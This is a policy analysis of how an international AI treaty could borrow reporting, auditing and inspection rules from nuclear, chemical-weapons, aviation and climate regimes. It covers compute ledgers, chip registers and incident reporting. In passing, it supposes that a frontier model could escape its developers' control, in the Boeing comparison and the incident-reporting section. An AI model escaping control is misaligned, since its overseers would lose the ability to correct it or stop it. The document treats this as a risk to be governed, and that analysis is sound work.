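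BIS, a bureau of the US Commerce Department, handles industry's duties under the convention. Under the act (BIS, 1998), an owner may refuse to admit inspectors "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must issue one if the paperwork shows that the site falls under the convention and that the OPCW chose it properly. A challenge inspection, which another member demands at a site it suspects, needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An FBI agent accompanies every team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, presumably to reassure companies that the visit isn't also an inspection by those agencies.

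Several other provisions cut deeper:

- The President may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.
- No sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory for analysis.
- Companies need not report, or accept routine inspections for, mixtures with less than 10% of a chemical on the convention's second list or 80% of one on its third.

A company that thinks an inspector took its secrets can also sue the American government. If the company shows a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. If the government loses, it must sanction the inspector for at least ten years, and it can try to recover what it paid from the inspector's home country.

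At the time, supporters of the convention objected to the first two provisions on the list. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), they believed that blocking a challenge inspection would violate a basic premise of the treaty, and that the convention would be weaker if other countries copied the American rules. The presidential veto has mattered less than they feared, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. The rule on samples applies to routine work, and under it a sample that gave a suspicious result at an American plant could not be sent to an independent laboratory abroad.

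Congress would probably treat an AI treaty much the same way. Model weights and training code are worth more to a rival than most chemical samples, and they can be copied in minutes. An American law might allow inspectors to examine a model only on American computers and let the President close any data centre to them. If the treaty's drafters expect such restrictions, they can negotiate secure on-site testing before Congress passes the implementing act.

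Courts can narrow the law further. After learning that her husband had made another woman pregnant, Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front doorknob and car door handles. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the court sentenced her to six years in prison. Read literally, the act covered her conduct, because it bans any use of a toxic chemical unless the use has a peaceful purpose or falls under another listed exception.

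In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. The majority reasoned that local police and state courts normally deal with such assaults, that the convention did not require a federal law so broad, and that Congress would have had to say clearly that it meant the law to cover such cases. The court did not revisit *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case about migratory birds. That decision held that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass the law needed to carry it out, even on matters it could not otherwise regulate. Three justices wanted to limit that power and would have ruled that the federal government could not use it to punish Bond.

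This dispute would matter less for an American law on large training runs, because Congress may regulate interstate commerce without any treaty, and a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is plainly commercial. The Congressional Research Service notes that the commerce power was not at issue in Bond's appeal. The parts of an AI treaty that reach individuals would be more open to challenge. A limit on publishing research into training methods, for example, would also have to satisfy the constitutional protection of free speech.

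### State accounting systems and Euratom

Nuclear safeguards require more of a national authority than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because international inspectors start from the authority's records. The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT requires each state to maintain a system to account for and control nuclear material. Plant operators measure and record what they hold. The state authority gathers these records and reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors then check the figures against their own measurements.

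The same agreement gives governments a reason to do this well. When the IAEA decides how often to make routine inspections, it must consider how effective the state's system is and how independent it is of the plant operators. A country with a competent, independent authority can therefore expect fewer visits. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement if the international staff could judge independence for themselves. The IAEA has reported that some states still have no such authority, and that others have one that lacks the legal powers, staff or independence from operators it needs.

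In the European Union, a supranational body, the European Commission, does much of this work. Under the Euratom Treaty, in force since 1958, plant operators must describe their installations to the Commission, keep records of their nuclear material and account for it. Commission inspectors may access the places, data and people concerned at any time. A government may send an official with them but may not delay the visit. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

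The Commission can also punish the company. The penalties, from mildest to most severe, are a warning, loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administration, and removal of the nuclear material. In 1990 it placed ANF, a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany, under outside administration after nuclear material had left the plant for the United States without the required notice. ANF went to court and lost. Euratom also legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian plants, an arrangement that slightly resembles the Baruch Plan, although the operators may use the material freely.

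States with large nuclear industries have accepted supranational oversight of nuclear technology for more than sixty years. But they agreed to it in favourable circumstances. Euratom's six founding members were already pooling their coal and steel under common institutions and had a shared court to settle disputes. They also exempted defence material from inspection, which protected the French weapons programme.

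During the negotiations on the NPT, the Soviet Union complained that Euratom amounted to allies inspecting themselves. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA therefore verifies Euratom's findings in the member states without nuclear weapons, and inspectors from both organizations visit the plants. A regional AI authority made up of allies would face the same complaint from China or Russia, and might also need an international body to verify its findings.

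A country that leaves Euratom also takes on more work. When Britain left in 2020, its Office for Nuclear Regulation had to take over the accounting and inspection that European officials had done for decades.

### How outsiders audit a regulator

Trager and colleagues propose a system of jurisdictional certification that draws on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. All three assess governments, while national officials oversee the airlines, shipping companies and banks.

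ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight under a mandatory programme since 1999. Its auditors work through a long list of set questions. They check, for example, whether the aviation law lets the regulator ground an aircraft and whether there are enough qualified inspectors. They also check whether the files show that inspectors examined an airline before certifying it and followed up the faults they found. ICAO publishes the share of satisfactory answers as a score. The auditors may look closely at how the regulator certified a particular airline, but they do so to test the regulator.

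In 2015 an ICAO audit found that the Thai regulator had issued airline certificates without adequate checks. ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern, and several Asian countries responded by stopping Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new aviation authority that year and had its airlines recertified, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. ICAO had imposed no fines, but Thailand depends on tourism and could not ignore other governments' response to the finding.

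The FATF is not based on a treaty, and its evaluators are mostly officials on loan from other countries. They assess a country's technical compliance, which is whether its laws and institutions meet each of 40 recommendations. They also assess effectiveness, which is whether these laws produce results, such as prosecutions, confiscated money and banks that report suspicious customers. The members then discuss the report and adopt it by consensus.

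Evaluating laws and results separately exposes a weakness that the OPCW's count of laws cannot. In a 2022 review of its own work, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its 40 recommendations on paper, up from 36% in 2012, but many still struggled to get results. Governments under pressure to pass an evaluation evidently find it easier to write laws than to apply them.

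An auditor of AI regulators would want both tests too. It could easily check that a licensing law exists. To judge effectiveness, it would need to know whether the authority had ever delayed a training run or refused a licence, and whether its staff could run a dangerous-capability test without the company's help. It could also review the evidence behind a sample of licences, which would reveal the most but also be the most likely to expose trade secrets.

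Speed is a harder problem, because the FATF plans about six years for a full round of evaluations, and AI developers go through many generations of models in that time. An AI auditor would need continuous data from national authorities between visits, as ICAO now collects, and the power to return at short notice when something looked wrong.

### AI institutes and regulators in late 2026

Most of the public bodies that best understand frontier models were not set up as regulators. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists five AI safety institutes as of August 2024, in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, began in 2023 without statutory power to demand access to a model or block its release, so it tests models by agreement with developers. The American one, renamed the Center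 for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, also works through agreements. It and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are both part of the Commerce Department, but BIS holds the legal powers over exports.

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test models together and compare methods. The network has no treaty and cannot require members to share results or act on them.

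The EU has gone furthest towards a regulator with power over frontier developers, and has reproduced part of Euratom's design. National authorities supervise most AI products and uses, but the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. Like Euratom, the AI Act excludes military uses, and it also excludes national security uses.

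Elsewhere, legal powers and technical testing often belong to separate bodies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, makes the science ministry responsible for enforcement, while the Korean institute does research and testing. In China, the Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot from the public until its provider passes a security assessment, though the agency's rules deal mostly with content.

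*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes to combine the two roles by turning the institutes into independent regulators that could withdraw licences, have AI systems deleted and pursue criminal cases. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and another to build applications that substantially extend a licensed model's abilities. Data centres would need a licence if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which takes about 250 chips if each sustains 4 × 10^14. A data centre of that size would need more than three years to train a model that required a licence, so the regulator would know about it long before then.

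The proposal would give an international body a proper counterpart in each country. But companies now share models with the institutes partly because the institutes cannot punish them, and they might share less if the institutes could. Aviation has handled a similar problem by keeping accident investigators separate from the officials who license airlines. A government could likewise have one body test models and another act on the results, as long as the enforcement body could compel access when a company refused the testing body.

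### Would national authorities shield their own companies?

Congress used the 1998 chemical weapons act to protect American industry openly. Protection is harder to detect when it isn't written into law, and the aviation record suggests that audits can miss it. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, had let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had the laws, trained staff and long experience that auditors look for, and ICAO's audit programme gave no public warning that the FAA was relying too heavily on Boeing.

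Other regulators limited the damage. China grounded the aircraft within a day of the second crash, and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded it only after most of the world had. European and other authorities insisted on reviewing the changes themselves before the aircraft returned to service.

Defenders of certification can therefore reply that an international body need not catch every lenient regulator if other countries can test the same product and refuse it. The EU's AI Office can already evaluate an American model that a company offers in Europe, whatever the American institute has concluded. But this check is weaker for AI than for airliners, which do their harm in service, when foreign regulators can see them. A frontier model could be stolen or escape its developers' control before anyone offers it for sale, and a foreign market regulator might not know that it existed.

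For that period, the nuclear arrangement is the better guide. The IAEA relies on the state's records but also takes its own measurements, and in much of the EU it does this in addition to Euratom's checks. The equivalent for AI would be some evidence about chips and training runs that did not pass through the national authority. Certification without such evidence seems adequate for ordinary product safety but too weak for a danger that arises during training.

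### Should expertise come before an overseer?

Another objection comes from people who accept the need for control but dispute the order of the work. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold. Konstantinos Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, welcomes the testing but is wary of the institution.

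Komaitis worries that a few companies control most of the computing power, the expertise and the access to the best models, so governments depend on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. A new global body would not by itself end that dependence. He would first build testing centres in many countries and connect them through common methods, accreditation, secure channels for sensitive findings and controlled access to models. He adds that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks in a language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

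His precedent is the internet. One organisation develops its technical standards, regional registries hand out its addresses, and ICANN coordinates its names, but none of them runs the network. Internet security developed in a similar way. The response to the Morris worm, which disrupted much of the internet in 1988, was disorganised. An American coordination centre opened afterwards, but it never became a world authority. Separate response teams formed for particular networks and countries, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began to connect them.

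The comparison with response teams is weakest where a compliance body matters most, such as when a government has decided to let its leading company skip a safety test. Response teams share warnings because a flaw in one network threatens all the others, and nearly everyone gains from fixing it. That government has no such reason to share. Komaitis himself notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and he takes this as a reason to spread expertise. It is a good reason, but the concentration also means that a handful of governments could withhold the information the network most needs.

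The network would still have to agree on its methods, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes a trade-off in how to do so. A group of like-minded countries can set standards quickly and has plenty of expertise, but other countries may not accept those standards as legitimate. The main international standards bodies have broad membership but are slow, typically revising a standard every five years.

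The chemical weapons record also counts against requiring national authorities to be in place before an international body is created. In 2013, after the OPCW had been at work for 16 years, 86 of today's 193 members still lacked a full implementing law. If governments had insisted on competent authorities everywhere before creating the organisation, they would still be waiting, and many of the states that have since passed laws would have had nobody to review their drafts or remind them to act. Komaitis is right that an AI body without technically able national counterparts would come to rely on the companies. But the few countries where frontier models are trained could build that ability within a few years, and an international body could start with them while helping the rest catch up.

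## What states must report

International inspectors can't choose which buildings to visit without knowing which ones exist, so compliance systems normally start with what governments report about themselves. An IAEA guide describes state declarations as the basis of the agency's verification work, and notes that late or careless ones make that work less efficient. The nuclear, chemical weapons and climate treaties differ in what states must report, how soon they must report it and who may read it.

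| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Quantities of nuclear material, plant designs | Weapons stockpiles, weapons plants, industrial chemicals above set amounts | Emissions, progress towards the state's own target, climate finance |
| First report | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect | Within 30 days of joining | By 31 December 2024 |
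| Later reports | Within 30 days of the end of any month with changes, and within 30 days of each stocktaking | Yearly, within 90 days of the year's end, plus forecasts before the next year begins | Every two years |
| Readers | IAEA staff who need the data, and the board if necessary | OPCW staff, and other members on confidential terms | The public |
| Checks | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors | Expert reviewers with no right to enter plants |

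### Nuclear material accounts

The standard terms for nuclear reporting are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state divides its plants into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator measures everything that enters or leaves. From time to time the operator stops and measures everything in the zone, much as a shop counts its stock. The state then reports how far the count differs from the books:

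material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a zone starts the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. According to its records, 105 kg should remain, but the operator measures 104.6 kg, so the material unaccounted for is 100 + 40 − 35 − 104.6 = 0.4 kg.

A gap like this could be theft or measurement error, since scales and chemical analyses are never exact and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters. If each of the four measurements has an independent error of about 0.3%, the combined error is about 0.46 kg, more than the gap. In its conclusion for each zone, the IAEA therefore has to give both the missing amount and the limits of accuracy.

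The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The 0.4 kg gap in the example means little on its own, but if the same zone lost that much in every period, the total would reach 8 kg after twenty periods. Inspectors therefore also look for repeated gaps in the same direction.

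Accounting works much less well at a large plant. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. A measurement error of 1% on 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of noticing a loss, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm, can detect only losses of at least about 3.3 times the error, which here is more than 260 kg. To detect the loss of 8 kg over a year with the same confidence, the plant would have to measure its plutonium to within about 0.03%.

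In 2003 Japan disclosed that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than expected, a shortfall of about 3%. Further study reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg. Nobody found evidence of theft, but accounting alone could not have ruled it out. Under the IAEA's standard terms, accounting is the fundamental measure, and containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, complement it. More frequent stocktaking also helps, because less material passes through the plant between counts.

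States must also describe each plant's purpose, capacity, layout and accounting procedures. Under the 1972 text, this information is due "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant, and the IAEA at first accepted 180 days' notice. The agency began to ask for the design as soon as a government decided to build in the 1990s, after it learned how much Iraq had built in secret. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, under which they declare uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research that uses no nuclear material.

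The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025. Many of these states have little or no nuclear material, and a small quantities protocol suspends most of their reporting duties. The agency's board tightened the protocol in 2005, but some governments have kept the original text. The agency now reports that it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for those states. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to decide whether to exempt states with little to report, since most countries have no large data centres and would resent having to file reports saying so. The treaty could exempt them, provided the exemption ended automatically when a large shipment of chips arrived.

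Iran is the most serious current case of missing reports. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. By 3 September, the IAEA had received no accounting reports on any safeguarded Iranian facility since the attacks (IAEA, 2025). The agency's last estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025. In September 2026 the agency still could not establish the stockpile's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

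Reporting that a plant exists may not help much either. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had not let inspectors in by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. To be useful, a duty to declare a site has to require its coordinates.

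### Chemical stockpiles and chemical factories

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a new member must state in its first declaration whether it has any chemical weapons, where they are, how much of each agent they contain and how it plans to destroy them. It must also declare any plants that have made chemical weapons since 1946. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States was the last of them to finish destroying its share, in July 2023.

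The yearly declarations cover ordinary industry, and states must give more detail about more dangerous chemicals. A site must normally report a chemical on the second list if it makes, processes or uses more than a tonne of it a year. One example is thiodiglycol, which ink manufacturers use and which can be turned into mustard gas. Industry makes the chemicals on the third list in much larger amounts, and sites must report them only if production reaches 30 tonnes a year. Many plants that make other organic chemicals must report if they produce more than 200 tonnes a year.

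For the third list, companies give only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so the OPCW can judge whether a plant matters without revealing its exact output to competitors. Importing and exporting countries both report their trade in listed chemicals, which lets the OPCW compare the two accounts. The figures often disagree, usually because customs offices count differently, so a mismatch is more useful as a reason to ask questions than as proof that anyone cheated.

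False declarations of weapons have been hard to expose. Libya declared its stockpile in 2004 but withheld some mustard agent, which the new authorities declared after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013. OPCW specialists found gaps in that declaration from 2014 onwards, and Syria amended it repeatedly without resolving most of them. For ten years the specialists could not establish what the declaration left out, and they gained much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

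Reports can also be late for legal and administrative reasons. The United States submitted its first industrial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2000, about three years late, because Congress had not passed the implementing act by the deadline and the Commerce Department then had to write the regulations. An AI treaty that required a chip register within months could face the same delay if national authorities had no legal power to collect the data.

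### Climate reports and expert review

Under the Paris Agreement, each state submits a biennial transparency report with an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its own target. Rich countries also report the climate finance they provide. Developing countries can use simpler methods where they lack capacity, and the poorest countries and small island states may decide when to report.

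Governments calculate most of these emissions rather than measure them. If power stations burn a million tonnes of coal, and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory records 2.4 million tonnes. The result depends on honest and accurate fuel statistics. In 2015 China raised its figure for the coal it had burned in 2012 by about 600 million tonnes.

Experts nominated by governments review each report, either remotely or during a visit. They ask questions, check that the report follows the common rules and recommend improvements, but they are not allowed to judge whether the state's target is ambitious enough. Other governments can then question the state, first in writing and then at a public session. This process can expose poor bookkeeping, but a government that falsified its fuel statistics would be hard to catch.

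Fewer than half of the parties met the first deadline, at the end of 2024. The next reports are due on 31 December 2026. In April 2025 the United States also missed the deadline for its yearly emissions inventory under the older UN climate convention for the first time, although its officials had already drafted it. A government can therefore stop reporting for political reasons even when its experts are able to do the work.

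Voluntary reporting produces similar results. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise to share information about their laboratories and vaccine plants each year, but in many years only about half have done so. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed system for checking compliance with the convention, partly because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information.

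### What the AI proposals would have states declare

MIRI's draft agreement has the most exact reporting rules of the AI proposals. As Scher and colleagues set it out, governments would have to report several things:

- **Chips.** Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government submits a register of every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. It gives the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The government updates it at least every 90 days.
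- **Transfers.** It gives at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and waits for the Coalition Technical Body to approve.
- **Training runs.** Before any run above 10^22 operations, it submits all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation.
- **Violations.** If a government discovers a run above the limits, it reports the run and stops it.

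Broken chips stay on the register until the technical body certifies their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a thousand chips as scrap and move them to a hidden site. The memory limit prevents an owner from using many slow chips with plenty of memory for a training run spread over several sites.

The 90-day updates would be too slow on their own. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is 30 times the agreement's limit of 10^24. The 14-day notice is meant to prevent this, because chips cannot lawfully be moved to a new site without it. But a data centre already on the register with 100,000 such chips could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours. No practical reporting deadline would give warning of that, so the draft adds continuous monitoring of how the chips are used.

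Belfield would build up the duties more gradually. Besides giving notice of frontier training runs, companies would report large data centres to their own government, and American cloud companies would report large jobs they run abroad. Auditors of the biggest data centres might later receive anonymised reports of how heavily the chips were used. His Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number. Most of this information would stay with national governments at first, so an international body would depend on them to pass it on.

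*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, describes a system in which two parties report the same event. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company that owns the computers would check that the notice existed before letting the developer use them. Nuclear accounting has a similar safeguard, because material balance reports include any difference between the amount recorded as shipped from one plant and the amount recorded as received at another. The check would be weaker for AI when the developer owns the data centres, as some of the largest developers do.

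### A ledger for compute

An international body could check chips in much the same way as plutonium, but more exactly, because chips can be counted without measurement error. If a site starts with 1,000 chips, receives 200 and ships 50, it should have 1,150. If an inspector counts 1,140, ten are missing.

It is harder to account for what the chips did. Suppose that a data centre has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. They work at 40% of that speed for 30 days:

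1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 operations

That is just above the limit in MIRI's draft, so the company could have trained a banned model during the month, but the total doesn't show whether it did. The company might instead have trained a hundred small models of 10^22 operations each, or trained nothing and only answered customers' questions. Generating one token of text takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters could generate roughly 5 trillion tokens with the same computation.

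To narrow this down, the operator would have to declare each large job. If it reported that 5 × 10^23 operations went to customers and 4 × 10^23 to an approved training run, 1.4 × 10^23 would remain unexplained, 14 times the amount above which MIRI would require approval. This gap is the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" in nuclear safeguards.

The unexplained amount may still come from a poor estimate. If the chips had worked at 50% of full speed rather than 40%, the month's total would have been 2.6 × 10^23 operations higher. An error of that size could hide 26 training runs at the approval threshold, much as a 1% measurement error could hide several bombs' worth of plutonium at Rokkasho. A compute ledger is much better at ruling out a very large training run than at finding small ones. For example, a centre with only 100 of these chips could not have reached 10^24 operations in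 the month even at full speed.

How quickly chips reach a given number of operations also depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, compared with about 18 days in the earlier example. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and that the chips run at half their maximum speed. Their draft counts the actual operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by changing format.

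Compute is harder to account for than plutonium in one respect, because past computation leaves no material to measure. An inspector who doubts last year's plutonium figures can weigh what is in the store. The compute ledger therefore has to come from logs that the operator could not alter later without detection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests cryptographic audit trails for this purpose. For example, the operator might file a short digital fingerprint of each day's log, and a log that was later changed would no longer match its fingerprint.

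### Is AI too intangible to count?

Sceptics of an "IAEA for AI" often object that AI is software, not a physical substance like uranium. Anyone can copy a model onto a disk, send it abroad in an afternoon and keep the original, so no government could honestly declare how many copies exist.

MIRI accepts that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, so its agreement concentrates on hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly argues that frontier training needs a great deal of computing power in large facilities that outsiders can detect, and that TSMC alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention already relies on the same approach, tracking precursor chemicals and factories rather than copies of information such as the recipe for sarin.

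Large data centres are easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Large data centres also stand out more because they use more electricity. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. A cluster of 16 needs about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home car chargers.

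The objection is therefore mostly wrong about frontier training, as long as such training still needs thousands of chips. But it does apply to finished models, because a register of data centres would not reveal who had stolen a model's weights or was running them on a few chips.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that a developer could also rent chips in a country outside the treaty. That country would have no duty to report the run, so the country where the developer is based would have to report it. The reports on foreign cloud jobs that Belfield proposes would cover such runs only where a cloud company from a member state owned the data centre.

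### Trade secrets and target lists

The nuclear rules limit how much a government must disclose. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs, and may not share what it learns with other governments, except for specific information that its board needs. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the agency's staff must be prepared to study it on the state's premises, so that no copy leaves the country. A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure the material going in and out without seeing the process itself.

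MIRI's draft borrows some of these protections. The technical body's staff could review code and data under supervision at the training site, with a log of who had looked at what. But the draft calls for all the code and data rather than a minimum. It also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so a British or French company's methods would go to the governments of its two strongest competitors.

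That rule makes sense if, as the drafters assume, Washington and Beijing would trust only their own analysis. It would still be a large sacrifice for any country with its own AI company. Governments could start by reporting less sensitive facts, such as the data centre, the dates and the size of a run in broad bands, and keep the code within the country unless something looked wrong. The bands would follow the ranges used in chemical declarations. But outsiders could not tell from such a report whether a developer had found a way to get far more from the same computation.

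Even a chip register contains military information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. The register in MIRI's draft would also show rivals where to strike. The draft presents it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but a defence ministry is unlikely to agree. Iran had declared the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow before they were bombed, and its officials later accused the IAEA of helping the attackers. Whether or not the accusation was fair, other governments will remember it when they are asked to report where their chips are.

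Governments will be tempted to leave facilities out of their reports, and the engineers who work at those facilities are the people most likely to know. MIRI's draft would let them report directly to the technical body, cancel any contract that forbade it and oblige member states to offer them asylum. This could expose a data centre that satellites would miss, though an engineer under close surveillance in an authoritarian state would still run a grave risk.

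### Incident reports as a first step

A treaty could begin with a duty to report incidents. Governments would tell one another when an AI system had caused serious harm, when someone had stolen a powerful model, or when a system had escaped its developers' control. Palacio's proposal for an AI version of the Paris Agreement includes mandatory incident reports, and the European leaders who called for frontier testing in September 2026 wanted them too.

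The nuclear precedent suggests that states can agree on reporting rules quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect in October. It obliges a state to report promptly any accident whose radioactive release may affect another country. The convention was useful to every country downwind, and it did not require the Soviet Union to open more plants to inspectors.

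An AI version would have similar advantages. Governments would not have to agree on a compute threshold first, and a report that a model had helped someone attack a hospital would not have to include the model's code. Much of the data already exists domestically. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a first report within 2 days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, and within 5 days of a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A treaty could require governments to pass on the serious cases.

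The comparison with nuclear accidents is weaker when a government wants to hide what happened. The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only after a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away had detected the fallout. A stolen model gives off nothing that a neighbour could detect, so a government could often hide the theft. Companies would also hesitate to report mistakes if they might lose their licence as a result. American regulators eased that problem in aviation by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, and by usually waiving penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

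Incident reports would also come after the harm, and would not reveal a secret training run that had gone smoothly. MIRI's slower route, in which each government first tracks its own chips, is closer to prevention from the start. At the next stage, the United States and China would also periodically disclose the abilities and hardware of their most consequential systems. A government can do both, tracking its own chips while it exchanges incident reports with others. Incident reporting could probably start sooner, because it requires the least sensitive information and would be useful even if no larger treaty followed.

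## Inspection and the right of access

Inspectors compare what a government has reported with what they find on site. The nuclear and chemical treaties provide for three kinds of visit. A routine inspection is a regular visit to a declared site. The IAEA can request an extra visit, called a special inspection, when a state's reports and the routine visits leave it unable to rule out diversion. In a challenge inspection, one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention accuses another and asks the OPCW to search a site in the accused member's territory, declared or not.

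| Inspection | Who orders it | Notice | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, nuclear | IAEA staff | 24 hours for most plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, a week elsewhere; some visits come unannounced | Nobody, but inspectors see only agreed points |
| Special, nuclear | IAEA | As soon as possible after consulting the state | The state, unless the board declares access essential and urgent |
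| Routine, chemical | OPCW staff | 48 hours for plants handling chemicals on the second list, 120 hours for the third | Nobody |
| Challenge, chemical | Any member | 12 hours | Only the OPCW's council, by a three-quarters majority |

Routine visits mostly go ahead as planned. According to UNODA, the OPCW met its target of 200 industry inspections in 2024 and carried out its 500th inspection in China. Special inspections are very rare. Scher and colleagues cite the best-known request, which North Korea refused. It followed intelligence about undeclared plutonium in the country.

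A legal right of entry doesn't guarantee access. The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran during the attacks of June 2025 (IAEA, 2026). The climate treaties include no right of entry, and the Paris Agreement requires its reviews to be "non-intrusive" and to respect national sovereignty.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared a nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors went there about twice a year during the 1980s and accounted for all the reactor fuel. Iraq was also learning to enrich uranium for a bomb, both in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites it never declared. Its largest effort used electromagnets to separate the isotopes, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War.

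The inspectors had done what their rules allowed. Routine access covers only "strategic points", which the agency and the state choose in advance for measuring or watching nuclear material. The neighbouring buildings were not among them. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it needed grounds for doubt, and Iraq itself had supplied nearly all of the agency's information about the country. The system was designed to detect whether declared material had gone missing, and Iraq was trying to make new material.

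After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites. In 1997 the board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to add to their safeguards agreements.

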